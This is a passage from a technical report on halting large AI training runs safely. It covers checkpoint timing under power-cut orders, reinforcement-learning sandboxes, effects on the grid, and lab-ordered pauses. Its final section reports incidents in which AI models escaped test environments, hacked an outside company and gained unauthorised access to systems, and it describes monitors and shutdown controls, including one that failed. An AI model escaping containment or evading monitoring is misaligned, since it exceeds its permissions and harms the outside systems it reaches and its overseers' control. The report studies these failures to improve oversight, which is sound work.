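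3. Load the copy on spare machines and, if there are enough of them, run a few steps and compare the loss with the original run.
4. Wind down reinforcement-learning work, then take and copy a final checkpoint.
5. Stop at the agreed time and use the outage for repairs. Google Cloud recommends that training clusters save, shut down completely and do all their updates at once before restarting.

If the outage moves forward, the operator still has the tested copy and can switch to the 30-minute procedure.

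### A 10-minute order, minute by minute

The run in this example uses 5,000 GPUs and has a 24 TB state, and an order requires the site to cut its power within 10 minutes. Copying the state off the GPUs takes 10 seconds, checking the files takes 30 seconds, and shutting down the servers and storage takes 3 minutes. The two columns differ only in storage speed.

| Time | 200 GB per second | 20 GB per second |
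|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The order arrives, and the software checks it and alerts the engineer | Same |
| 1:00 | The engineer has not cancelled, so the software sends the stop signal | Same |
| 2:00 | The last step ends, and the servers copy the state off the GPUs | Same |
| 2:10 | Writing begins, and the GPUs start to power down | Same |
| 4:10 | All 24 TB written | 2.4 TB written (10%) |
| 4:40 | Checkpoint checked and published, and shutdown of servers and storage begins | 3 TB written (13%) |
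| 7:00 | Shutdown nearly complete | 5.8 TB written (24%), and the software has to give up the save and begin the shutdown |
| 7:40 | Site is down with a complete checkpoint | Shutdown continues |
| 10:00 | Deadline | Site is down without a new checkpoint |

The slow save fails the test above long before 7:00. At 2:40, after 30 seconds of writing, it needs another 19.5 minutes and only 7 minutes and 20 seconds remain. Abandoning the save then loses nothing, since it could not have finished in time, and lets the site cut its power more than four minutes earlier.

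Saving only the weights doesn't solve the problem. The slow storage needs 6 minutes and 40 seconds to write their 8 TB, so the write would end at 8:50. The full checkpoint needs storage that writes at least 92 GB per second, and even that speed leaves no time for a retry.

Starting the save earlier would help the slow run more. A save that begins at least 13.5 minutes before the order would finish in time, so a grid operator's preliminary alert should trigger one. Without an alert, the run's operator can write routine checkpoints back to back. The checkpoint under way when the order arrives has about a one-in-three chance of finishing before the shutdown has to begin. Averaged over both outcomes, the run would lose about 25 minutes of work. On 5,000 GPUs at $5 per GPU-hour, that is roughly $11,000, hardly enough to justify storage that is ten times faster.

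### How a stop goes wrong

The operator may not learn that a stop failed until the run restarts, possibly days later. These are the main faults and their first signs.

| Fault | What the operator sees | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| The stop interrupts the save | Missing files or an "incomplete" marker, and the run restarts from an older step | Publish a checkpoint only after checking every file |
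| The final save overwrites the last good copy | No checkpoint loads, or its files come from two different steps | Write each save to a new folder and keep at least two complete ones |
| GPUs wait for one that has failed | The log records the stop request, and then nothing more happens | Set a timer that ends the job if it stalls |
| The record of the latest checkpoint is out of date | Training restarts from step 0 although checkpoints exist | Update the record last, and check it before shutting down |
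| The signal never reaches the training program | The log has no stop request, and monitoring tools list the run as crashed | Rehearse the stop on the real cluster |

A stalled exchange between GPUs is the hardest of these to handle because it keeps the current step from ending. A handler that waits for the step to end before saving would wait until the scheduler kills the job. JAX's documentation demonstrates the problem with four processes that add up numbers together, one of which fails.

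The Kempner Institute's software has a timer for this case that forces the program to exit. The institute says the notice should be longer than the timer, but its example gives 120 seconds of notice and the timer defaults to 600 seconds. With those settings, Slurm would kill the job eight minutes before the timer ran out. The institute suggests a timer of about 90 seconds for runs that save quickly. A timer that is too short can end the program during a save that is working normally.

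A timer frees the machines but doesn't save the training state, which may still be intact in GPU memory. An emergency save could get around the stalled exchange by having every server write its own share without contacting the others. Each share would need to include its step number, because some GPUs might have applied the last update and others not. The checking software would publish the checkpoint only if all the step numbers matched.

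Protection against overwriting can also block a save. NVIDIA's AutoModel software won't overwrite a published checkpoint. Suppose a checkpoint for step 1,200 has already been published, but the run restarts from step 1,000 and a stop order arrives just as it reaches step 1,200 again. The final save then fails with an error. This is still the right default, since the existing copy may be the only good one. The operator can avoid the conflict by giving each restart its own folder.

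Microsoft's *Dealing with Preemption*, a guide for jobs on its cloud, explains that Azure may announce that it is taking back a machine and then not do so. A job that saved and exited on the warning will have stopped unnecessarily. If the operator is sure that a real warning will end in a forced shutdown, the job can save and keep training until the machine is taken, but after an order to cut power it has to stop.

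### Reinforcement learning with unfinished work

In reinforcement learning, an operator can use the procedures above for the trainer's weights and optimizer state. Unfinished attempts are harder to handle because their text, files and running programs have to match when the run resumes. The operator can discard them, save them, or move them elsewhere before the stop.

Discarding unfinished attempts is the simplest procedure and suits short windows. *RLAX* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Apple in which a central controller records the model version, the position in the list of tasks and the random-number state about once per training step. After an interruption, the controller loads the latest record and issues the same tasks again, so the system never has to save the model's working memory for half-written answers. Higher-priority jobs took the system's machines several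 times during the experiments, and the researchers saw no change in the learning curve afterwards. The tasks were programming-contest problems, which need no long tool sessions. An operator whose attempts take hours would lose much more work by discarding them.

Unfinished attempts are easier to save if the run limits what the model can do. In *SPROUT* (2026), a system for training on software-engineering tasks, every command must finish before the model's turn ends and no program may continue in the background, so a copy of the files made between turns is enough to resume an attempt. This limit rules out tasks that require the model to start a server or leave a browser open.

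*Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes a method for training models that operate graphical interfaces. The method also saves running programs, including the browser's memory, but it closes open network connections when it restores an attempt. The paper's tests compare what the model sees before and after a restore, and they don't guarantee that the restored attempt will behave identically to the original if outside services are involved. If the model has placed an order on a remote website or changed a record there, restoring a local copy can't undo it. The safe course is to discard any attempt that had an open session with an outside service when the stop began, unless the session only read data. It is better still to point such sessions at a simulated service that the operator can save with everything else.

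DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, keeps the attempts on separate machines from the trainer. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* that the program controlling each attempt used to run alongside the trainer on the GPU machines, which the company's scheduler often takes back for other jobs. When the GPU job ended, the program stopped but the sandbox survived. To recover, the system used recorded results from a log of past commands, so that it didn't run a command with side effects twice. Since DeepSeek-V4.1, the program and the sandbox have both run outside the GPU pool. When the scheduler takes the GPUs, the training software has the platform pause every sandbox, and each one resumes at the next request.

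This arrangement would also suit a partial power cut. About 160 ordinary servers can hold around 380,000 sandboxes, so leaving them on while the GPUs shut down would take little power. But a paused container keeps its state in the server's memory and swap space, and can't recover it after a full site power cut. A paused microVM (a lightweight virtual machine) is safer because the platform writes its memory to a snapshot, provided the snapshot is on storage that survives the cut. Huang and colleagues' performance tests don't cover pausing, so an operator should time it with thousands of sandboxes before relying on it in a 10-minute plan.

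Stopping a reinforcement-learning run therefore takes a few steps before the trainer saves. The controller stops issuing new attempts and gives running commands a short time to finish, perhaps 30 seconds. It then saves or pauses the attempts that are between commands and discards those still running one, because nobody can tell whether an interrupted command took effect. Finished attempts should be saved with the version of the model that produced them. They remain usable after the restart unless the trainer has to fall back to an older checkpoint.

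### Runs spread over several sites

When a run spans several sites, the effect of stopping one depends on how the sites divide the training. Aljbab and Barrak crashed one worker under several such arrangements. Six stopped completely, including the common ones in which all GPUs exchange gradients at every step. Two kept going because their workers don't wait for all the others. In one of these, the remaining workers processed data 17.9% faster after the loss, but the model learned no faster than in a run without a fault. The tests used eight GPUs in one cluster, so they show which arrangements stop but give little indication of how long recovery between sites would take.

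If each site holds only part of the model, every site has to stop at the same step, and the shortest notice given to any of them sets the window for all. The site that receives the notice has to pass it on immediately, and the plan has to allow time for the message to reach the others.

If each site holds a full copy of the weights, as Meta's groups of GPUs do, the threatened site can leave the run. It finishes the current exchange and signals the others to continue without it. It doesn't need to save the weights, because the other sites have them, so it can meet a 10-minute order even if its storage is slow. It does need to pass on its position in the data.

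A broken link between sites is harder to handle, because each side may conclude that the other has shut down. Both could then continue separately and publish different checkpoints for the same step. A single coordinator should decide which side continues, and the other side should save under a separate name and stop.

### Many jobs saving to one storage system

A power order usually covers a whole site, so every job there may try to save at once. Suppose five runs, each with a 24 TB state, share storage that writes 200 GB per second. If they all write together, each gets 40 GB per second and needs 10 minutes. In the timeline above, writing has to end by 6:30. By then each run would have written 43% of its data, and none would have a usable checkpoint.

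If they take turns instead, each needs 2 minutes, and two finish saving before the cutoff. The other three fall back to their last routine checkpoints and can shut down their GPUs right away, which also lowers the site's power sooner. Real systems may do worse than this estimate, because write requests on Lablup's cluster spent most of their time in a queue even when only one job was saving.

Queue order should depend on how much work each save would protect. A simple measure is the number of GPUs multiplied by the time since the last complete checkpoint, divided by the size of the new one. If two runs each use 5,000 GPUs and have checkpoints of the same size, but one last saved five minutes ago and the other two hours ago, the second should go first. Its save would protect 10,000 GPU-hours of work, compared with about 400 for the other.

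Schedulers generally signal jobs without checking what else is writing to the storage, so a site needs a small program that holds this list and releases the jobs one at a time. Runs also need to stagger their routine checkpoints, so that the storage is less likely to be busy when a stop order arrives and the runs at the back of the queue lose less work.

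## Lowering power without disturbing the grid

Every stop procedure ends with the site drawing less power. If demand drops by hundreds of megawatts within a second, it disturbs the grid for everyone else on it. The operator therefore needs a ramp-down, a controlled reduction in power draw over seconds or minutes, and has to fit it into the stop time.

### What happens when demand disappears

Power stations have to produce almost exactly what customers use from moment to moment. When a large customer stops drawing power, the generators at first keep producing the same amount, and the surplus energy makes their rotors spin faster. The frequency of the alternating current, normally 60 hertz (Hz) in North America, also rises until the stations cut their output.

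Voltage also rises, mainly near the customer that disconnected. Heavily loaded lines lower the voltage, so utilities connect banks of capacitors to keep it up. When the load disappears, the lines lower the voltage less but the capacitors are still connected, so it can climb above the level that nearby equipment tolerates. Protective systems at other sites may then disconnect those sites as well.

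This has happened at least three times since 2024 in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes the earliest case. It was published by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the US and Canadian grids. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. Automatic switches disconnected the line and then reconnected it several times, as designed, in case the fault had cleared by itself. Each reconnection caused another short circuit, so the voltage nearby dipped six times in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds and cut the voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal.

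About 1,500 MW of data-centre demand left the grid. The utility had not disconnected any of the sites; their own controls had switched them to backup power. Many of these controls counted voltage dips, and after three dips in one minute they typically kept a site on backup until staff reconnected it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours.

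### 3,800 megawatts in Virginia

A much larger drop followed on the morning of 22 July 2026. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents the grid operator PJM's account and preliminary findings from Dominion, the local utility. One of two parallel wires on a 230-kilovolt line had pulled out of its metal sleeve, apparently because badly tightened bolts let the joint overheat.

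| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:56:09 | The line disconnects, reconnects at once and trips again |
| 07:56:25 and 07:56:30 | Each end of the line reconnects and trips again |
| 07:56:33 | Dominion logs the loss of 2,970 MW of load |
| 07:57:25 and 07:57:30 | The last attempts fail, and the line stays off |
| 07:57:40 | Another 1,099 MW leaves |
| 07:57:40 to 07:58:14 | Three capacitor banks disconnect, which lowers the voltage |
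| 07:59:05 to 07:59:55 | Two reactors, which also lower the voltage, connect |
| 08:06 | The balance of supply and demand is back within PJM's limits |

The protective switches worked as designed and cleared each fault in two or three cycles of the current, or at most 50 milliseconds, but the data centres disconnected anyway. According to PJM, the loss of the first group raised the voltage, which caused the second group to disconnect. The two groups add up to 4,069 MW, but PJM measured a fall of about 3,800 MW, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. Some of the first group may have reconnected before the second disconnected.

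The fourth dip came 21 seconds after the first, and the load loss appears in the log three seconds later. That timing would fit the controls that NERC found in 2024, which count voltage dips, although Dominion's preliminary findings don't identify a particular control as the cause. Customers moved their load back to the grid within 30 minutes, much faster than in 2024.

Frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz, compared with 60.047 Hz in 2024. PJM reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, while the applicable standard allows 30. PJM reported no effect on reliability. *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, Reuters, 2026) quotes the head of Ting Labs, whose home sensors recorded voltage disturbances from Washington to Chicago. The company's customers in northern Virginia reported flickering lights and noises from their refrigerators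 and air conditioners.

In the two events, every 32 to 41 MW of lost load raised the frequency by a thousandth of a hertz, assuming it started close to 60 Hz. At that rate, the Atlanta site described earlier, with 636 MW of computing equipment, would raise the frequency by roughly 0.015 to 0.02 Hz if it stopped instantly. A grid the size of the eastern US can absorb that easily. The same drop in load would matter more in Texas, which has a separate and much smaller grid, and near the site, where the voltage would rise.

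A bigger danger is that many sites might stop together. *Large Load Disturbance Events*, from the power-system engineering group ESIG, compares the problem to the 2003 North American blackout. Generator owners had then chosen protection settings that made sense for each machine but disconnected a great many at once. A stop order could have a similar effect if it reached every large training site in a region and software carried it out within seconds.

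These events are evidence about sudden drops in general. Neither PJM nor Dominion describes what the computers were doing, and batteries and generators probably kept most of them running. A training run at such a site might have continued without interruption while the grid lost as much demand as a small city uses.

### Why training makes power swing

A training run disturbs the grid even if it never stops, because its power draw keeps rising and falling. Choukse and colleagues measured GPUs drawing close to their rated maximum while they compute and close to idle power while they exchange gradients. The cycle repeats about once a second or once every few tens of seconds, depending on the job. When many unrelated jobs run together, one job's peaks offset another's troughs, but in a synchronised run every server's power rises and falls at the same time, so the swings add up.

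The danger depends on how fast the power swings repeat, because parts of the grid have natural frequencies at which small, regular swings build up into large oscillations.

| Swings per second | What can start to oscillate |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Regions of the grid joined by long transmission lines |
| 1 to 2.5 | Generators in the same power station or close together |
| 7 to more than 100 | The shafts of turbines and generators |

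In the production job that Choukse and colleagues recorded, most of the energy in the power swings lay between 0.2 and 3 Hz. They describe this range as close to the natural frequencies of both long transmission lines and generator shafts, but the shaft frequencies they give start at 7 Hz. The recording is therefore better evidence that such jobs could cause regional oscillations than that they could break shafts. Power in other jobs may swing faster, so a utility's limits have to cover the whole range.

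Checkpoints add slower and deeper dips in power. During a blocking save, every GPU waits, so the site's power drops sharply and then jumps back up. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a NERC measurement of one 50 MW block of a 200 MW training site. For about a quarter of a second, the block's power changed at 1.9 times rated power per second. If the rating is the block's own 50 MW, the total change was about 24 MW.

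Saving more often protects the run but disturbs the grid more. The earlier example of a 100,000-GPU run with a 12-second blocking save every 2.7 minutes would produce more than 500 of these dips a day. Asynchronous saves shorten the dips. Following the advice to save as soon as a grid alert arrives can also disturb the grid. If every training site in a region starts a blocking save on the same alert, their demand drops together and then returns together, when the grid has little in reserve. Sites could avoid this by saving asynchronously or by each waiting a random few minutes before saving.

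Liu and colleagues propose that data centres tell the grid operator in advance when checkpoints may cause their power use to dip. The operator first calculates which patterns of power use the network can tolerate and sends them to the data-centre company. The company plans its work within those limits, then sends back its expected power use and the periods in which checkpoints may occur. The operator schedules enough reserve to cover a dip at any point in those periods. The two sides can do this without sharing the operator's network model or the company's workloads. Liu and colleagues tested the scheme only in simulation, on a small standard test grid and a modified model of New York's grid. The exchange would also suit planned stops, since a site that knows when it will shut down can give the grid notice.

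### Three ways to smooth the power

Choukse and colleagues examined three remedies. All of them can help with a stop as well as with ordinary swings.

**Filler computation** keeps the GPUs busy when the training computation pauses. A program called Firefly checks each GPU's activity every millisecond and runs matrix multiplications whenever the activity falls. It could hold a GPU at up to 100% of its rated power and slowed training by less than 5%. But the filler wastes electricity, and the monitoring takes up processor cores that the training job may need. The filler also shares a software context with the training program, so a crash in one can bring down the other.

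Power limits built into the GPU avoid most of those problems. NVIDIA's GB200 hardware lets an operator set how fast power may rise and fall, a minimum power level, and a "stop delay", the time the GPU holds that minimum after its work ends. When researchers tested this on real hardware with an artificial load and a minimum of 65% of rated power, the GPUs held that level after the load stopped, then reduced power at the programmed rate, as an orderly ramp-down requires.

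In a simulation of a real training job, setting the floor at 90% increased energy use by 10.5%, or about 250 megawatt-hours a day for a run averaging 100 MW. Even that may not satisfy a strict utility. The floor can't go above 90% of rated power and short peaks can reach 110%, so power can still vary by 20% of the rated level, enough for a 100 MW job to break a 10 MW limit. Using the floor also wears out the hardware, which has a lifetime counter to track this.

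**Batteries in each rack** waste much less energy. They charge while the GPUs exchange data and discharge while the GPUs compute, so the load on the grid stays nearly constant. This result also comes from simulation, and Choukse and colleagues consider batteries too expensive as the only means of covering a full shutdown. If a 100 MW load vanished at once, a battery that reduced the grid's load evenly to zero over three minutes would have to absorb 2.5 megawatt-hours. Backup batteries are a poor substitute because operators keep them full, which leaves no room for surplus power. The smoothing batteries in the simulation stayed a little over half charged.

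The researchers recommend batteries for the constant swings in power and GPU limits for starting and stopping. They also propose a monitor that detects dangerous oscillations and responds in stages, from slowing the GPUs to cutting off circuits. The monitor could also cut power to a training run without notice, and the run would then have to resume from its last routine checkpoint.

### Fitting the ramp into the stop

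If a utility allows a site's power to change by at most $r$ megawatts per second, removing $\Delta P$ megawatts takes

$$t_{\text{ramp}} = \frac{\Delta P}{r}$$

For the 636 MW at the Atlanta site, the limits below are hypothetical, since each utility sets its own.

| Ramp limit | Time to bring 636 MW down to zero |
|---|---|
| 10 MW per second | 64 seconds |
| 3.5 MW per second | 3 minutes |
| 1 MW per second | 10.6 minutes |

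The site in the last row could not meet a 10-minute order, even if the run stopped without saving its progress. A site with a 5-minute obligation, such as the one PJM has proposed, would need a ramp limit of at least 2.1 MW per second. An operator should check that the ramp limit in its connection contract allows it to meet the deadline in its curtailment terms.

In the 10-minute example, the GPUs can lower their power gradually while the servers write the checkpoint to storage, with their power floor or filler work preventing a sudden drop. A three-minute ramp would use about 16 megawatt-hours at the Atlanta site, which costs $1,600 at $100 per megawatt-hour.

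Some stops should have no ramp. If the coolant pumps have failed, a power floor of 65% would overheat the chips within seconds. If the site is running on batteries, filler work uses up energy needed for the save, and a ramp no longer helps the grid because it has already lost the load. The stop software should therefore release the power floor at once on a cooling or battery alarm.

### Rules for staying connected

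Regulators are working mainly on ride-through, the ability of a site to stay connected during a short voltage or frequency disturbance.

| Body | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT (Texas) | Voltage and frequency ride-through for large computing sites | In force since 1 August 2026 |
| NERC, first phase | Registration of large sites, connection requirements and data on how they react to faults | Federal deadline of 31 December 2026 |
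| NERC, later phase | Minimum ride-through, and recovery of load after a fault | Draft white paper posted in July 2026; standard expected in 2027 |
| PJM | Ride-through for large computing sites | Submitted to federal regulators in November 2026 |
| CAISO (California) | Ride-through, recovery, ramp limits and monitoring | Proposed in June 2026 |

Texas acted first because its grid had already lost large loads many times. *Large Electronic Load Ride-Through Requirements*, a presentation by an ERCOT engineer (Gravois, 2026), reports many events over three years in which large electronic loads tripped or cut their consumption during a fault that the grid's protection handled correctly. Most of these loads were not AI sites. Of the Texas events since 2023 that NERC (2026) lists, three involved a single industrial customer, one involved oil and gas sites together with cryptocurrency mines, and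 the rest involved only cryptocurrency mines.

According to ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026), the Public Utility Commission of Texas approved the rule on 9 July 2026. Utility Dive reports that sites face no immediate penalty for failing to ride through a qualifying disturbance. They have 90 days from ERCOT's request to find the cause and another 90 to write a corrective plan.

Industry representatives objected to the cost and to ERCOT's authority over retail customers, and litigation may follow. One of them, Goostree, puts the cost at $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt in E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*. For a site like Atlanta, that would be $318 million to $636 million, or 1.3% to 2.6% of its estimated cost. That is substantial but hardly prohibitive, and the estimate comes from companies that opposed the rule. Cooper, who heads the battery system seller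 ON.energy, has the opposite interest. In *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* (2026), he writes that the first sites built to the Texas standard are about to come online, and he takes this as proof that firm rules need not slow construction.

Federal rules are further behind. On 16 July 2026, six days before the Virginia event, FERC ordered NERC to submit its first enforceable standards for computing sites by the end of the year. They would apply to sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more, whose owners and operators would have to register with NERC. The first phase covers connection requirements and technical data, and Wharton confirmed that it sets no minimum for ride-through. According to Utility Dive, NERC will plan further standards by March. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*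 that NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November.

PJM has dealt with a similar problem before. Wind and solar farms used to disconnect during minor disturbances because of the settings on their electronics, and PJM adopted voluntary guidelines for them in 2019. This time its officials want requirements in place before new sites connect.

These rules can miss repeated voltage dips if they count them over too short a period. ESIG's *Integrating Large Loads Performance Requirements* cites a transmission company, ATC, that requires large customers to ride through three events in 10 seconds. In the 2024 Virginia incident, no 10-second period contained more than two dips, so a site with a counter that disconnects it at the third dip in a minute could have disconnected without violating ATC's requirement. A better rule would cover the whole sequence in which the local utility reconnects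 a faulty line, which lasted 82 seconds in 2024.

Riding through a dip is also harder for one large run than for a building full of separate jobs. Batteries can hide a 50-millisecond dip completely, and the capacitors in server power supplies may be enough in a hall without batteries. But if one of the 12,500 servers in a 100,000-GPU run fails to ride through, the other GPUs soon finish their step and wait for it, and their power falls towards idle even though the site has stayed connected. If the run then needs 10 minutes to restart, the grid loses most of the load for that time.

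ESIG warns that load which stays low after a fault can lead to overloads, instability and, in the worst case, cascading outages. Rules on ride-through therefore usually come with recovery rules, which set how fast a load that dropped during a fault has to return. A training operator could meet a recovery rule with filler computation or a power floor while the run restarts, then lower power slowly if the restart fails.

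### Slowing down instead of stopping

An operator can also cut power by running the GPUs more slowly. Most of a busy chip's power goes into switching its transistors, and this part is roughly proportional to the clock speed times the square of the voltage. A slower chip can run at a lower voltage, so in the ideal case switching power falls with the cube of the speed. If 30% of a site's power is fixed and 70% follows this rule, the total at relative speed $s$ is

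$$P(s) = 0.3 + 0.7\,s^3$$

Cutting power by 25% requires running the GPUs at 86% of full speed, and cutting it by 30% requires 83%. Real chips have to run somewhat slower than this, because they can lower their voltage only so far.

By this estimate, a run on 100,000 GPUs that cuts its power by a quarter for three hours loses about 25 minutes of training, worth roughly $205,000 at $5 per GPU-hour. Stopping for the same three hours would cost $1.5 million, plus the cost of restarting. A stop sheds four times as much power, but a grid operator could get the same reduction by slowing four such sites by a quarter, for little more than half the cost of stopping one and with no restarts.

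Two trials suggest that real clusters can do this. The software company Emerald AI ran the first in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2025, with Oracle, NVIDIA and the local utility, Salt River Project. Its control software cut the power use of a 256-GPU cluster in a commercial data centre by 25% for three hours during peak demand, without batteries or new hardware. The cluster ran a mixture of AI jobs, each labelled with how much delay its owner would accept. The software slowed or paused the flexible jobs and protected the others.

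Emerald AI ran the second trial in London with the cloud company Nebius, NVIDIA and National Grid, which owns the transmission network in England and Wales. The cluster cut its power by 30% in under 40 seconds, without advance notice. That is fast enough to meet any of the grid deadlines described earlier that require only a partial cut. At the Atlanta site, a 30% cut at that speed would remove 191 MW at nearly 5 MW per second, which could exceed the utility's ramp limit.

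The firms that reported these results stand to gain from them. Emerald AI sells the software, NVIDIA has invested in Emerald AI and sells the GPUs, and cloud companies can connect new sites sooner if utilities accept that the sites are flexible. The figures are plausible, since the model above gives similar savings. But the Phoenix cluster drew at most about half a megawatt, even assuming the 2 kilowatts per GPU of current racks, and its designers chose the mixture of jobs.

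It is less clear that the results would hold for a single synchronised run. In a mixed cluster, the software can pause a quarter of the jobs and leave the rest at full speed. In an ordinary synchronised run, pausing a quarter of the GPUs stops all of them, and slowing a quarter makes the rest wait. The operator has to slow every GPU by the same amount, which delays the whole run. Owners of a frontier model may accept much less delay than the owners of flexible jobs in Phoenix did.

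A uniform slowdown is technically simple because every GPU accepts the same kind of power limit and no software has to choose between jobs. It also shrinks the power swings between computing and communication, since it lowers the peaks but not the troughs. The main unknowns are how evenly tens of thousands of GPUs slow down and how quickly the limit reaches them all. A laboratory could measure both in an hour on its own cluster. In Meta's design, groups of GPUs each hold a full copy of the model, so another way to lower power is to have some groups leave the run while the others continue at full speed.

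Slowing a run can't satisfy an order to cut power to zero, as in some of the curtailment rules, because a chip that is switched on but idle still draws power. Such an order requires a full shutdown, but the run can slow down first. A run that drops to 75% of its power on a preliminary alert keeps training, reduces its load on the grid immediately, and has less power to ramp down if the order to stop arrives.

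## Halting a run by decision of a laboratory or a government

A laboratory or a public authority can order a halt while the power, cooling and network still work. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their training because of how their models had behaved. They mainly stopped reinforcement learning and evaluations, in which a model uses tools and may affect systems outside the laboratory until someone stops it.

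### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes several overlapping stops. OpenAI paused training because its models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and because its next model, Astra, showed early signs of reaching the "Critical" cybersecurity level in the company's safety framework.

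| What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|
| Frontier models running in research clusters with code execution or tools that could reach the internet | From just after the incident; a limited path for running code returned "fairly quickly", and the rest resumed case by case |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
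| Astra training and evaluations that fell short of the new security standard | Until each moved to a more secure environment, with safety research first in line |

Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued during OpenAI's two-week pause. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), other research and work on customer products also continued. OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its research environments, attack them in tests and extend its monitoring.

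According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the new safety and security requirements for the training environment had to be in place before the company lifted its hold on the large run. On 1 September the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI had called the large run "planned" in August but wrote in September that it had "restarted" it, so it is unclear whether any training had taken place before the hold. If none had, the hold only postponed the start and required no checkpoint or time to stop. Neither statement gives the time between the decision to pause and the moment any run stopped.

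### A stop that took two and a half hours

OpenAI's next pause began on 20 September, when a research model in a training run gained limited internet access that its environment should have blocked. This time the company published a timeline. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it 3 minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) says the failure caused confusion about whether the run should have stopped at all. Someone stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement.

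A month earlier, OpenAI had described a faster procedure. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

| | August procedure | 20 September |
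|---|---|---|
| Alert | Within 30 minutes | Within 15 minutes |
| Response | 30 minutes to clear the alert, then a pause | 3 minutes to acknowledge, then about 2.5 hours to stop |
| Total | About 1 hour | Up to 2 hours 48 minutes |

It's unclear from accounts of the incident whether the alert belonged to the highest class, so the one-hour limit may not have applied. Detection was faster than the target, and nearly all the delay came afterwards. At the median pace measured in *Belayer*, each agent could have made about 19 tool-using attempts in two and a half hours, compared with 4 in half an hour.

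The person who acknowledged the alert needed a rule for when the automatic stop did nothing. A laboratory could set a short limit, perhaps two minutes, after which that person must end the run without asking anyone. No one would first have to work out why the software had not stopped the run.

OpenAI afterwards paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Before resuming, it required further red-teaming (deliberate attacks on its own defences) and confirmation that it had closed the gap.

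The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models resumed on 1 October. By then it had repaired weaknesses found in the tests and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. The 11 days match a start date of 20 September, so the wider pause, which OpenAI decided on later, was probably shorter. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the public announcement to 23 October, three weeks after training resumed. Neither article mentions an outside check on whether OpenAI had met its own conditions. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses at OpenAI in a separate review earlier in the year, and they had not verified those repairs either.

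### Anthropic's narrower pause

After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped internal ones. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, but not lower-risk ones, for several weeks (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). An environment is the setting in which a model attempts a task and receives a score.

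To resume training, Anthropic built a classifier to detect when a model tries to probe or escape its environment. In evaluations, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic modified the training version so that it would not teach the model to evade monitoring. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for manual review or an updated classifier. Anthropic does not say how long it took to halt training after deciding to do so.

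A classifier-based control halts a single task and leaves the run going, so a false alarm causes very little disruption. It works only on behavior the classifier recognizes, so a laboratory still needs a way to stop the whole run.

An outside commentary, *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, notes that neither company paused everything and calls the stop to reinforcement learning plausibly much more expensive than the stop to evaluations. Anthropic had already accepted another delay in April, when it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month because it was creating environments faster than it could check them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and reinstated them only once they were fixed.

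### Whether anyone has promised to stop in time

Of the two companies' accounts of their pauses, only OpenAI's includes a time limit for a stop, which is 30 minutes. This limit is an instruction to staff about one class of alert, and OpenAI can change it at any time.

Anthropic once made a broader promise to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but it rolled this back in February 2026 in an update to its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The new version includes a public list of safety goals. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* quotes Anthropic's description of these as "no hard commitments", although the company says that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it. Such goals can't oblige Anthropic to stop a run within a given time, but the policy does commit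 it to publishing a risk report every three to six months.

Neither company cites a legal duty to stop as a reason for its pauses. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay Astra. In that case the government received notice of the halt but had no part in ordering it.

### Why more notice can be worse

In an ordered halt the power stays on, so even slow storage has time to write a checkpoint. The danger is that the model keeps acting until the stop, and a longer warning gives it more time to do so. The time to keep short is therefore

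$$t_{\text{exposure}} = t_{\text{alert}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{cut}}$$

where the terms are the times to raise an alert, to decide, and to remove the model's ability to act. Saving a checkpoint doesn't appear in the sum if the operator cuts the model off first. In reinforcement learning, an operator can shut down the machines that generate answers and call tools, and block their network access, while the trainers finish writing. Weights on their way to a disk can't take any actions.

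If the model's behavior is the reason for the halt, the order of steps in the stop procedures described earlier changes. The operator most needs to stop the commands still running, so the procedure has to omit the short grace period they would otherwise get before a power cut.

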